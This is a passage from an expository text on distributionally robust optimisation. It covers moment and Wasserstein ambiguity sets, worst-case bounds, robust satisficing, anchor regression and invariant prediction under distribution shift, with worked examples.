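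The 10% tail bound is the same for a linear score built from a thousand inputs as for a single input. If only the mean and covariance of the inputs are known, a weighted sum of them can have any distribution with the implied mean and variance, as Kuhn and colleagues show. Gert Lanckriet and colleagues used this fact in 2001 to train classifiers with a guaranteed limit on their error rate.

### Ruling out strange shapes

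A designer who knows more about the shape of the distribution can shrink the set of possible distributions. The table gives the largest probability of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations.

| What is known | Largest probability |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 10% |
| Also symmetric | 5.6% |
| Also a single peak | 4.4% |
| Also symmetric with a single peak | 2.5% |
| Normal distribution | 0.13% |

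Limits on the *support*, the range of possible outcomes, can also tighten the bound. If demand never falls below 95, its mean of 100 is only 5 units above that minimum, so the probability of reaching 190 is at most $5/95 \approx 5.3\%$.

These restrictions give limited help, since even a symmetric distribution with a single peak can make the event 18 times as likely as a normal distribution does. The restrictions can also fail under distribution shift. If a clinic starts to receive patients from a second, much older population, the distribution of a measurement may go from one peak to two.

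### Moments that come from data

Nobody knows a mean or variance exactly. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, therefore allow for errors in both. With an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

$$(E[z] - \hat\mu)'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}(E[z] - \hat\mu) \le \gamma_1 \quad\text{and}\quad E[(z-\hat\mu)(z-\hat\mu)'] \preceq \gamma_2\,\hat\Sigma.$$

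The first condition keeps the true mean within an ellipsoid around the estimate. The second limits the spread around $\hat\mu$ in every direction to $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance. Delage and Ye showed how to choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ from the sample size so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

Suppose the merchant's figures come from 100 past days. Allowing two standard errors for the mean gives $\gamma_1 = 0.04$, which puts mean demand between 94 and 106. A similar allowance for the variance gives $\gamma_2 = 1.3$ if demand is roughly normal. The robust order falls from 122.5 to about 119, and the guaranteed profit falls from \$680 to \$617. Most of this \$63 drop is due to the possibility that mean demand is only 94. More data would raise the guarantee towards \$680 but not above it, because the shape of the distribution would still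 be unknown.

The confidence applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. For a shop in another city, the merchant would have to base $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on something else, such as the differences between existing shops.

### Computing the robust decision

The dual problem has few unknowns but one constraint for every possible outcome $z$. If the mean and covariance are known and the loss is piecewise linear, the constraints for each piece amount to requiring that a quadratic function of $z$ is never negative. This holds exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the problem is a *semidefinite program*, which standard software can solve.

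Adding information can make the problem harder to solve. If the components of $z$ cannot be negative, we need the quadratic function to be non-negative only for such $z$, but checking this is NP-hard in general. *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP* (Delage, 2015) describes the resulting conflict between choosing a set that captures what the designer knows and having a workable algorithm. This form of duality also requires a criterion that is linear in the distribution, such as expected loss. *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* (2026) studies criteria that distort the probabilities, for which this duality fails, and instead derives conditions that the worst distribution must satisfy.

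Size is another obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and their covariance matrix has 11 billion distinct entries. Methods that use only gradients avoid the steps that need the most computation. *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (Thilakasiri and Boob, 2026) presents one that updates the decision, the multipliers and the current worst case together in one loop. In the smooth case, its error falls at least as fast as one over the number of steps. Thilakasiri and Boob tested it on a moment-based learning problem with the Mushroom dataset, a standard benchmark that is much smaller in scale than image problems.

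### Logistic regression as a worst-case rule

One robust method based on moments is already used at a very large scale, though its users rarely think of it that way. It arises from *logarithmic loss*, under which a forecaster announces a probability $q(z)$ for every outcome and loses $-\log q(z)$ when $z$ occurs. The *entropy* of a distribution is the expected loss of a forecaster who announces that distribution when it is true. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid showed in 2004 that, under general conditions, the robust forecast given a set of moment constraints is the distribution with the largest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints.

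The reason is short. With finitely many outcomes, the maximum-entropy distribution typically has the form $p^*(z) = e^{\lambda \cdot f(z)}/C$, where $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Announcing it leads to the loss

$$-\log p^*(z) = \log C - \lambda \cdot f(z).$$

This is a constant plus multiples of the functions whose averages are known, so the expected loss is the same under every distribution in the set. Any other forecast has a larger expected loss when $p^*$ is true, and therefore a larger worst case.

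Suppose a die averages 4.5 instead of 3.5. The maximum-entropy forecast gives probabilities that rise from 5% for a one to 35% for a six, and its expected loss is 1.61. The expected loss is also 1.61 if the die shows only fours and fives, equally often. A forecaster who gave probability only to those two numbers would have an infinite loss if a six came up. Unlike the merchant's worst distribution, the worst distribution here covers all six faces, because the loss equals $\log C - \lambda \cdot f(z)$ at every outcome.

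For classification, let $y$ be 0 or 1 and hold the distribution of the inputs $x$ fixed. Suppose we know $E[y]$ and $E[xy]$, which training data let us estimate. The robust forecast is then *logistic regression*, which gives $y = 1$ the probability $1/(1 + e^{-s(x)})$ with $s(x) = b + w \cdot x$. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the multipliers, and ordinary maximum likelihood finds them. The expected loss is

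$$E[\log(1 + e^{s(x)})] - b\,E[y] - w \cdot E[xy].$$

The first term depends only on the inputs, and the moments determine the other two. The expected loss therefore stays the same under any change in the relation between $x$ and $y$ that preserves the two averages.

For example, suppose a symptom score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the fitted probabilities of disease are 20%, 50% and 80%. If the true rates become 30%, 30% and 90%, $E[y]$ and $E[xy]$ stay the same. The model's average loss also stays at 0.565, although its probabilities are now wrong for every group. But if the inputs also shift, so that every patient has a score of −1, the loss rises to 0.639.

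The same reasoning applies to the last layer of many neural classifiers, which is a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. If training minimises the loss over that layer, its average loss does not change under any shift that preserves both the distribution of the features $x$ and $E[xy]$, their average product with the labels $y$. This addresses the worry about scale, since nobody has to write an equation for images. But the guarantee covers a narrow family of shifts, and checking whether $E[xy]$ has changed requires labels from deployment.

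Other losses lead to other methods. Minimax risk classifiers, for instance, can minimise the worst-case error rate given similar averages.

### Knowing every moment can still be too little

Adding moments to the list does not always overcome the caution of worst-case decisions. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, prove that for some problems even the complete infinite list of exact moments gives no useful guarantee.

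Their proofs use different distributions with the same moments. For example, suppose one distribution gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, and another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. Both have mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, but they have no outcome in common. Distributions on more points can share more moments, and distributions on an infinite sequence of points that grows extremely fast can share all of them.

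In one version of the stock-ordering problem, with the merchant's original prices, demand is almost always 200 under the first distribution. Under the second, it is 1 on more than 99% of days and 80,200 on about one day in 400. The two distributions have all the same moments. An order of fewer than 20 units earns under a tenth of the possible profit if the first distribution is true, and a larger order loses money if the second is true. Choosing the order at random does not help. For any fraction, however small, there is a pair of distributions for which no policy earns that fraction of the best profit under both.

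Setting a price is just as hard. Cristi and colleagues construct $N$ distributions of what buyers will pay that have the same moments but whose good prices lie in $N$ separate ranges. Any random pricing rule chooses a price in at least one of these ranges with probability $1/N$ or less, and it earns little if that range is the right one. Two distributions would not be enough to show this, because a seller could pick at random between a good price for each and obtain a reasonable share of the revenue under either.

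In the *secretary problem*, candidates arrive in random order and an employer must accept or reject each on the spot, succeeding only by picking the best. With many candidates, an employer who knows the distribution of their quality can succeed about 58% of the time, while an employer who knows only the distribution's moments can guarantee 37%. A classic rule achieves the same 37% without using the moments, by rejecting roughly the first 37% of candidates and then accepting the next one who is better than all before.

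Despite these results, two moments alone still guarantee the original merchant 85% of the best profit, because the merchant's standard deviation is only 0.3 times the mean. In the stock-ordering example above, it is about 20 times the mean. The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every list of moments, but particular lists can still give good ones. The construction also needs outcomes without an upper limit. On a bounded range, such as pixel brightness, the complete list of moments determines the distribution. In practice, though, a designer has only a short list, which leaves tail and threshold probabilities largely undetermined.

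### Rewriting other sets as moment conditions

Moment conditions can also describe ambiguity sets that look quite different, such as a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains the distributions reachable from a reference distribution by moving its probability a limited average distance. Tian and Zeng (2026), in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a standard device to write such a set in moment form. They consider pairs of points, each made up of a point in the reference distribution and a point its probability moves to. One group of conditions fixes the probability of each reference point, and one further condition limits the average distance moved. This works if the reference distribution has finitely many points, as a training set does, but may fail if it is continuous. A million distinct training examples give about a million conditions, so the problem is still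 large in moment form.

Tian and Zeng also offer an alternative to duality. Their algorithm finds the best decision against a short list of distributions, searches for a distribution that makes this decision unacceptable, adds it to the list and repeats. The search first chooses a set of outcomes and then their probabilities. On the instances they tested, the algorithm was substantially faster than the dual methods they compared it with. It also outputs the worst distributions, so a user can see whether a decision is cautious because of a plausible danger or because of an implausible distribution, such as one in which demand is always either 85 or 160.

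When the loss is linear in the uncertain quantity, the two kinds of set can give the same worst case. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) proves that the means of all distributions in a Wasserstein ball form a ball of the same radius around the reference mean. If the reference mean is 100 and the radius is 6, the mean can be anything from 94 to 106. With a linear loss, the expected loss depends only on the mean, so limiting the mean to this range gives the same worst case as the whole Wasserstein ball.

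For other losses, a designer can impose both moment constraints and a Wasserstein ball, which can lower the worst-case risk. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) recommends this only if the moment information is reliable enough to hold for every distribution in the set. A merchant moving to a new city cannot assume this, since the mean and spread of demand may change along with its shape. A Wasserstein ball on its own allows all three to vary.

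## Limiting the worst case by distance from the training data

A designer who cannot rely on any particular average can instead assume a limit on how far the whole distribution moves. The ambiguity set is then a ball of all distributions within a chosen radius of the reference distribution. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a ball, unlike a moment set, can shrink as data accumulate until it contains only the reference distribution.

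### Reweighting cases and moving them

*Relative entropy*, $R(p\,\|\,q) = E_p[\log(p/q)]$, is a *divergence* that compares how probable each case is under two distributions. If $q$ is a training sample, any $p$ at a finite relative entropy from it only reweights the cases in that sample. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the sample can include cases that never occurred in training.

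Suppose 99% of the patients in a clinic's training data are 45 years old and 1% are 5. If the share of children rises to 2%, the relative entropy is 0.004. If instead everyone is 0.4 years older, the relative entropy is infinite, because nobody in the training data was 45.4. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 years in both cases, since the first shift moves 1% of the probability by 40 years.

Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest choosing the distance to suit the flaw in the data. For measurement noise of limited size, they propose a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far each case moves. For outliers they propose total variation, a divergence that measures the share of probability that differs, and for samples from a different population they propose a Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. To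 use a Wasserstein distance, the analyst must also decide how to measure the distance between two cases, such as how many years of age count as much as ten points of blood pressure.

### Computing the worst case

For a relative-entropy ball of radius $r$, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{R(p\|q)\le r} E_p[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r + \lambda \log E_q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}.$$

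The second term is the value that the multiplier rule assigns to an action. Here the minimisation determines $\lambda$ from the radius, so the decision maker no longer chooses it.

If a classifier has an error rate of 5% and the radius is 0.1, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0.725$ and gives a worst-case error rate of about 17%. The worst-case distribution multiplies the weight of every misclassified case by 3.5 and the weight of every other case by 0.87.

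This calculation only reweights losses that occur in the reference distribution, so if the classifier made no errors in its training sample, the worst-case error rate is zero at any radius. Reversing the order, so that the limit applies to $R(q\,\|\,p)$, allows cases that are absent from the reference distribution. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case error rate is then 9.5% for the classifier with no training errors and 21% for the one with a 5% training error rate. A radius is therefore meaningful only once the designer has chosen the distance and its direction.

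The formula for a Wasserstein ball is

$$\max_{W(p,q)\le r} E_p[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma r + E_q\!\left[\max_{z}\left(\ell(z) - \gamma\,\|z-\hat z\|\right)\right]\right\},$$

where $\hat z$ is a case from the reference distribution, $z$ is a place it could move to and $\gamma$ is a price per unit of distance. Suppose that the classifier gets 5% of cases wrong, that another 10% lie 0.5 units from the nearest input it gets wrong, and that the remaining 85% lie 4 units away. With a radius of 0.1, moving the nearby 10% uses up 0.05. The other 0.05 is enough to move a further 1.25% of cases by 4 units. The worst-case error rate is 16.25%, and the formula gives the same number at $\gamma = 1/4$.

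Finding the inner maximum requires searching over all possible inputs for each training case, which can be hard for complicated models. The relative-entropy formula requires only an average over the training data, and Şen and colleagues note that gradients therefore take less computation.

Enlarging the ball does not always change the decision. The merchant in the earlier example sells stock at \$10 a unit, and the normal distribution of demand from that example serves here as the reference distribution. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 6, demand can fall by 6 units on average, which costs \$60 for any sensible order. The guaranteed profit falls from \$716 to \$656, but the best order is still about 125 units. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) recall this property of stock-ordering problems in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*.

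### Which assumption narrows the bound

A worst-case error rate of 17% may be too high for the classifier to be useful. Suppose the designer knows that users fall into two groups, with an error rate of 2% for 90% of users and 32% for the other 10%. The average is still 5%. The table shows the worst case at a radius of 0.1 under different additional assumptions.

| Assumed to stay the same | Largest error rate |
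|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| Group shares | 16% |
| Error rate within each group | 10% |
| Both | 5% |

Fixing the group shares barely lowers the worst-case error rate, because the worst distribution raises the smaller group's share only from 10% to 17% and increases the error rate mostly by making errors more common within both groups. If the shares are fixed, the error rates within the groups rise slightly further, to 9.5% and 71%. Fixing the error rates within the groups is much more effective. If both the shares and these rates are fixed, the overall error rate is 5% at any radius.

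The more useful assumption, that the error rates are stable, is also harder to check. The designer can count the members of each group without labels, but checking the error rates requires labels from deployment. The stability assumption is a coarse form of the covariate-shift assumption, which Amodei and colleagues called untestable.

Extra information does not always narrow a bound. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) studies bounds on the average effect of a treatment when outcomes may move within Wasserstein balls. If the cost of a move is the sum of one cost for background variables and another for outcomes, knowing the background variables does not narrow the bounds. It may narrow them if the cost cannot be separated in this way.

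### Combining distance with known averages

Sometimes the designer knows a few averages of the deployment distribution. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, use them to choose a better reference distribution. They take the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from the training data among all those with the known averages, following the principle of *minimum discriminating information* that Kullback proposed in the 1950s. This distribution gives each training case $z_i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda\cdot\psi(z_i)}$, where $\psi$ contains the features with known averages and $\lambda$ has one multiplier for each. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn then put a ball around the new reference distribution and keep only the distributions in it that have the known averages.

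Suppose the classifier's designer learns that the smaller group will make up 30% of users. The first step triples that group's weight and gives an error rate of $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 32\% = 11\%$. By default, the method keeps the error rate within each group fixed, because the known averages give no reason to change it. The ball then allows some departure from these rates. At a radius of 0.1, measured in the reversed order that Sutter and colleagues use, the worst-case error rate is 27%.

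They justify the first step with a theorem that if a large sample from the training distribution happens to have the known averages, it will almost certainly resemble the distribution chosen in that step. This is a good argument if the shift is like an unusual draw from the training distribution, but it is weaker if the shift has a cause, such as a new scanner, that may also change the relation between inputs and labels.

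In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a classifier for heart disease on 20 patients drawn from the oldest fifth of the men in a dataset of 303 people. They also gave the method the average of every input and of the label over the whole dataset, accurate to 0.001. For some radii, its error rate was close to that of a logistic regression trained on all 303 patients. This is impressive with 20 biased examples, but a hospital would rarely know the frequency of the disease in a new population so exactly, and the radii that worked well could be identified only afterwards. On simulated data with covariate shift, the method did about as well as importance weighting with the exact weights, and its results varied less.

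Sutter and colleagues also tested their method on *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how well another would do. Using records from a simulated warehouse, they assumed that the costs were unknown but the behaviour of the stock was known, so they could calculate how often each rule would lead to each combination of stock and order. With small radii, their estimates of the new rule's cost were more accurate and less variable than those from importance weighting. This result depends on knowing the shift almost completely, which is realistic when the designer causes it by changing the rule.

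Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, combine the two kinds of distance in one ambiguity set. Each training case has a value and a weight, and both may change within a limit on the total change. If only the values may change, the set is a Wasserstein ball, and if only the weights may change, it is a divergence ball. In the earlier example, the classifier has 10% of cases close to an error. If reweighting is measured by relative entropy and moves by distance times the new weight, and their sum is at most 0.1, the worst-case error rate is 24%, compared with 17% for reweighting alone and 16% for moves alone.

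The weights must average 1, either overall or within chosen parts of the data. The second version is a conditional moment constraint. For example, requiring the weights to average 1 within each group of users fixes each group's total weight.

Blanchet and colleagues proved a general duality theorem for these sets, but only for outcomes in a bounded range. They conjectured that the theorem fails without this restriction when there are infinitely many conditional constraints. Chen and Roth (2026), in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, found other conditions under which duality holds for unbounded outcomes and losses. The main one is that mixing in a suitable reference distribution can repair any small violation of the constraints. Another prevents very rare events with enormous losses from contributing to the worst case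 as the violations shrink to zero. Chen and Roth also give an example in which repair is impossible and duality fails. The dual formula then still gives an upper bound on the worst case, but the bound may be too high. They apply the theory to divergence balls whose members must agree with observed features of the deployment distribution.

When several sources describe the same population, a designer can build one set of distributions from each source and keep only the distributions that belong to every set. Şen and colleagues prefer this to merging the sources into one larger set because it rules out more distributions. But deciding whether several Wasserstein balls overlap is NP-hard in general, and divergence balls around independent samples of a continuous quantity almost never overlap. Their approximation treats each set separately and links the results with linear and quadratic corrections.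 The resulting bound is safe, and the computation it requires grows with the total amount of data, rather than with the product of the sample sizes as in exact methods. For a neural-network classifier trained from noisy averages and histograms, the approximation roughly halved the gap to the best achievable loss compared with using either kind of information alone.

### A radius for sampling error and a radius for shift

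Statistical theory gives precise results on how large the radius must be to cover the difference between a sample and the distribution that produced it, but this is a different problem from covering a shift in the distribution itself. For Sutter and colleagues' method with $k$ kinds of case, $n$ examples and radius $r$, the chance that the true risk exceeds the computed bound is at most $(n+1)^k e^{-rn}$, provided that the deployment distribution is exactly the one their first step would choose with unlimited data.

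With four kinds of case, limiting this chance to 5% requires a radius of 0.031 for 1,000 examples and 0.00006 for a million. Within the smaller ball, an error rate of 5% can rise only to 5.2%. A shift that doubles the error rate to 10% is at a distance of at least 0.017, almost 300 times the smaller radius. Collecting more data therefore removes the protection against shift as well as the allowance for sampling error. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of most guarantees for distributionally robust optimisation, which require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows and so protect only against overfitting.

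Wasserstein balls can be too large. In general, the radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ is the number of inputs, if $d$ is greater than 2. With ten inputs, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. Later work proved guarantees with a radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ for linear models and some other problems, but these guarantees also cover only the distribution that produced the sample.

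Researchers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train with several radii on one part of the data and keep the radius with the smallest loss on the rest. If the data are split at random, both parts come from the same distribution, so the procedure finds a good radius for sampling error rather than distribution shift, and may well choose a tiny one. Holding out a whole hospital or a later year tests each radius against a real shift, though the next shift may be larger.

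### Fixing an acceptable loss instead of a radius

A hospital may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than a radius. *Robust satisficing*, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from an acceptable expected loss $\tau$. It then chooses the action $a$ with the smallest $k$ for which

$$E_p[\ell(a)] \le \tau + k\,W(p,\hat p) \quad\text{for every distribution } p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the training sample. The number $k$ measures how quickly the loss can grow as the distribution moves away. Distributionally robust optimisation, by contrast, guarantees nothing beyond the ball.

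Li and colleagues compare the methods in a small example that we can read as choosing a dose $x$. The effect is $xz$, where $z$ is the patient's sensitivity, and the loss is the distance of the effect from 1. Every patient in the training data has $z = 1$. Ordinary training gives a dose of 1, and so does distributionally robust optimisation for every radius below 1. If the acceptable loss is 0.6, robust satisficing gives a dose of 0.4. If sensitivity doesn't change, the lower dose is worse, with a loss of 0.6 instead of 0. If sensitivity triples, the lower dose is better, with a loss of 0.2 instead of 2. If sensitivity halves, it is worse again, with a loss of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

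They also prove upper bounds on the excess loss in deployment. Let $L$ be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. For distributionally robust optimisation, the part of the bound due to the shift is $L$ times the distance that remains between the ball and the deployment distribution. For robust satisficing, it is $k$ times the whole distance, and $k$ is at most $L$. Both bounds also include a penalty for caution, which grows with $r$ for the first method and $\tau$ for the second. How the two methods compare depends on what the designer knows about the shift.

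If the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, distributionally robust optimisation has a better bound than robust satisficing. A ball of that radius around the training data contains the deployment distribution, so the part of the bound due to the shift is zero. In simulations with two products and 500 random shift directions, distributionally robust optimisation also had lower losses overall than robust satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training.

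If the designer knows the direction of the shift but seriously underestimates its size, robust satisficing can have a better bound than distributionally robust optimisation. When $k$ is half of $L$, for example, its shift term is no larger as long as the guessed size is at most half the true size. Li and colleagues tested both methods on ten shops that order stock in advance and face rising demand. When the guess was much too small, robust satisficing had the lower total cost. When the guess was too large, the result depended on the price of advance orders. If they were cheap, the shops ordered far too much under distributionally robust optimisation, and their costs were higher than with ordinary training. If they were expensive, it could still cost less than robust satisficing.

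In these tests, the designer calculated $\tau$ from a guessed shift. A hospital could instead take $\tau$ from its own standards, without guessing the shift, but the guarantee would then let the error rate grow with the distance, and the hospital would not know how much growth to expect.

The ambiguity set can also include knowledge about the direction of the shift. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies a planner who chooses where to run experiments. It represents drift by moving the distribution in a specified direction, and selection bias by making some kinds of site gradually more likely. Choosing sites to protect against the worst shift of the specified kind led to smaller average bias and smaller worst-case errors under shift than existing methods.

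### Predicting a treatment effect elsewhere

*Distributionally Robust Treatment Effect* (Xu and Yang, 2025) applies a Wasserstein ball to a standard economics question. A randomised trial shows that job training raises earnings in one place, and a government wants to predict the effect in another place where it has no data. The ball surrounds the trial population's joint distribution of earnings with and without training.

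With squared error and an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the best prediction is the average effect in the trial, however large the radius. The method would then say nothing about how well the result travels. Xu and Yang therefore let the worst case also multiply the prediction by a random weight close to 1. If $\tau^*$ is the average effect in the trial and $V$ the variance of the effect between people, their recommended version chooses the prediction $\tau$ that minimises

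$$\sqrt{V + (\tau^*-\tau)^2} + \delta\sqrt{2+\tau^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the radius. The prediction shrinks towards zero as $\delta$ grows. If the effect is the same for everyone, the shrinkage starts only after $\delta$ passes a threshold. If it varies between people, it starts immediately. No trial reveals $V$, because nobody is observed both with and without training, so the method gives a range of predictions.

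Xu and Yang reject basing the radius on sample size, because it would then shrink to zero in large samples. They also reject choosing it by cross-validation, because there is no data from the target population to test against. They recommend trying many radii to find the *breakdown point*, the radius at which the predicted effect no longer covers the programme's cost. The user then compares this radius with a familiar difference, such as the distance between two subgroups of the trial.

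Their example uses artificial data modelled on an American training programme of the 1970s, with an average effect of \$1,333 a year. The lowest recorded cost of such training was \$118 per person, or about \$14 a year over ten years. The lower end of the range of predictions falls to this annual cost at a radius of 0.14. By comparison, the distance between the earnings of people with and without a previous job is at least 1,154. Xu and Yang conclude that the result is not very robust to distribution shift.

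That conclusion depends on the unit of money, because their distance adds squared differences in earnings to squared changes in a weight that has no unit. With earnings in dollars, changing the weight can increase the error a lot while adding very little to the distance, so a tiny radius is enough to overturn the result. With the same figures in thousands of dollars, the formula gives a breakdown point of about 14.4, and the difference between the subgroups is 1.154. The result then holds under a shift twelve times as large as that benchmark.

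## Using relations that stay fixed while other things change

A limit on how far a distribution can move treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not anything could cause them. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a ball large enough to cover the shifts that matter may also contain distributions that the process behind the data could never produce, while a smaller ball may leave out some of those shifts. A designer can instead assume that one relation stays fixed, such as the effect of schooling on wages, and let other parts of the distribution change a lot.

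### Two slopes before and after a shift

In the schooling example, $y = 2x + u$, where $x$ and $u$ have variance 1 and covariance 0.3. Least squares gives a slope of 2.3 and the instrument gives 2. Predicting $bx$ leaves the error $(2-b)x + u$, whose average square is

$$(2-b)^2\,E[x^2] + 2(2-b)\,E[xu] + 1.$$

If nothing changes, this is $0.09 - 0.18 + 1 = 0.91$ for least squares and 1 for the instrument's slope. Least squares predicts better because people with more schooling also tend to have more ability, and its steeper slope reflects this.

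Suppose that a lottery sets schooling independently of ability, with variance 4. The middle term disappears, and the expected squared error is $0.09 \cdot 4 + 1 = 1.36$ for least squares and still 1 for the true slope of 2. The true slope's error stays at 1 under every distribution of schooling, as long as the equation and the variance of $u$ do not change. For linear models, the true effects are therefore the best choice when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily strong. But interventions are rarely that strong, and for a moderate shift a slope between 2 and 2.3 can have a lower expected error than either.

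### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a way to find such intermediate slopes. An *anchor* is a variable that may influence the others but that none of them influences, such as the hospital or year a record comes from. For a prediction error $r = y - bx$, let $Pr$ be the part of the error that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. Anchor regression minimises

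$$E[(r - Pr)^2] + \gamma\,E[(Pr)^2].$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the method accepts less and less correlation between the errors and the anchor, and the estimate approaches two-stage least squares with the anchor as the instrument. If the anchor in the schooling example is $z$, the slope is

$$2 + \frac{0.3}{0.75 + 0.25\,\gamma},$$

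which falls from 2.3 at $\gamma = 1$ to 2.15 at $\gamma = 5$ and approaches 2. The computation is an ordinary least-squares regression on transformed data.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, this objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts that move the variables along the directions in which the anchor moved them in training. The mean square of these shifts is at most $\gamma$ times that of the anchor's effect in training. In the example, $z$ contributes $0.5z$ to schooling, with a mean square of 0.25. With $\gamma = 5$, a shift may replace this contribution with one whose mean square is up to 1.25, which raises $E[x^2]$ from 1 to up to 2. The table gives the expected squared error of three slopes.

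| Slope | No change | $E[x^2] = 2$ | $E[x^2] = 4$ | $x$ independent of $u$, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The anchor slope of 2.15 increases the loss by only 0.02 when nothing changes, and it is at least as good as the true slope until $E[x^2]$ reaches 4. The theorem does not cover the last column because the lottery breaks the link between schooling and ability, which a shift in the anchor's contribution would preserve.

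Researchers often do the opposite and adjust for the hospital or year, which removes its influence from the data and corresponds to $\gamma = 0$. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the true effect is 1, but least squares estimates it as 1.66 and adjusting for the anchor gives 2. If the input then shifts by 1.8 units, the expected squared error is 5.0 using the true effect, 4.7 using least squares and 6.2 using the adjusted estimate. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has an error of 4.3.

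*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that the ambiguity set is therefore an amplified version of the variation already in the training data, rather than a ball around the training distribution. The designer still has to choose $\gamma$, which sets the size of the set as a radius would, but $\gamma$ is easier to interpret than a relative entropy. For example, $\gamma = 9$ allows a new hospital to differ three times as much as the existing ones typically do, in the same directions.

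An anchor does not have to be a valid instrument. Growing up near a college might raise wages directly, or be related to ability because of where able parents choose to live. In either case, anchor regression can no longer recover the true effect of schooling, but its prediction guarantee still holds in the linear model. This is a large practical advantage, because a hospital almost certainly affects its patients' outcomes through more than the inputs of a diagnostic model.

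Predictions based on the true effect can be worse than those from least squares. Suppose $u$ contributes $0.3u$ to schooling, and the average of $u$ is 2 units higher in a new city. The expected squared error is then 5.0 for the true slope and 4.2 for least squares, because the least-squares slope is steeper and picks up some of the rise in ability. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the true effect does worse than least squares at every size of shift. The true slope protects against changes in schooling but not in the unobserved causes. Anchor regression can protect against both, but only if the anchor moved the unobserved causes in the training data too.

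### An old family of estimators with the same guarantee

Econometricians had been computing the same estimates since the 1950s for a different purpose. The *k-class* estimators minimise $1-\kappa$ times the least-squares loss plus $\kappa$ times the loss of two-stage least squares. Jakobsen and Peters (2020) showed in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* that these estimators coincide with anchor regression at $\gamma = 1/(1-\kappa)$ when the anchors are not among the predictors. The slope of 2.15 corresponds to $\kappa = 0.8$. They also proved a worst-case guarantee for the general case, in which some anchors serve as predictors. This guarantee holds even if there are too few instruments to determine the true effect, or if the researcher wrongly leaves a variable out of the equation.

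Limited-information maximum likelihood also belongs to this family, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it, because the guarantee covers only a $\kappa$ fixed in advance and this method computes $\kappa$ from the data.

Jakobsen and Peters also propose an estimator, PULSE, that avoids choosing $\kappa$ by hand. Among all coefficients whose errors pass a test of being uncorrelated with the anchor, it picks those that predict best in training. With the Anderson–Rubin test and 1,000 observations in the schooling example, slopes from 1.87 to 2.12 pass, so PULSE gives 2.12, the closest to the least-squares slope of 2.3. If the instrument is so weak that every slope passes, PULSE gives the least-squares slope itself, which offers almost no protection. In simulations, its estimates varied less than those of two-stage least squares, and it did better in several settings with weak instruments.

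### Searching for a stable relation

Anchor regression fits one linear equation to inputs chosen in advance. Other methods use training data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or years, to try to find which inputs have a stable relation to the label.

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the inputs. A subset passes if the distribution of the label given those inputs appears to be the same in every environment. The method keeps only the inputs that belong to every passing subset. If the environments differ little, many subsets pass and the method keeps few inputs. Testing every subset also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets.

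*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM, 2019) replaces the search over subsets with learned features, so it can in principle work on images. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the original guarantee that, for linear models and under certain conditions on the data and training environments, a classifier that is invariant in training remains invariant in all other environments.

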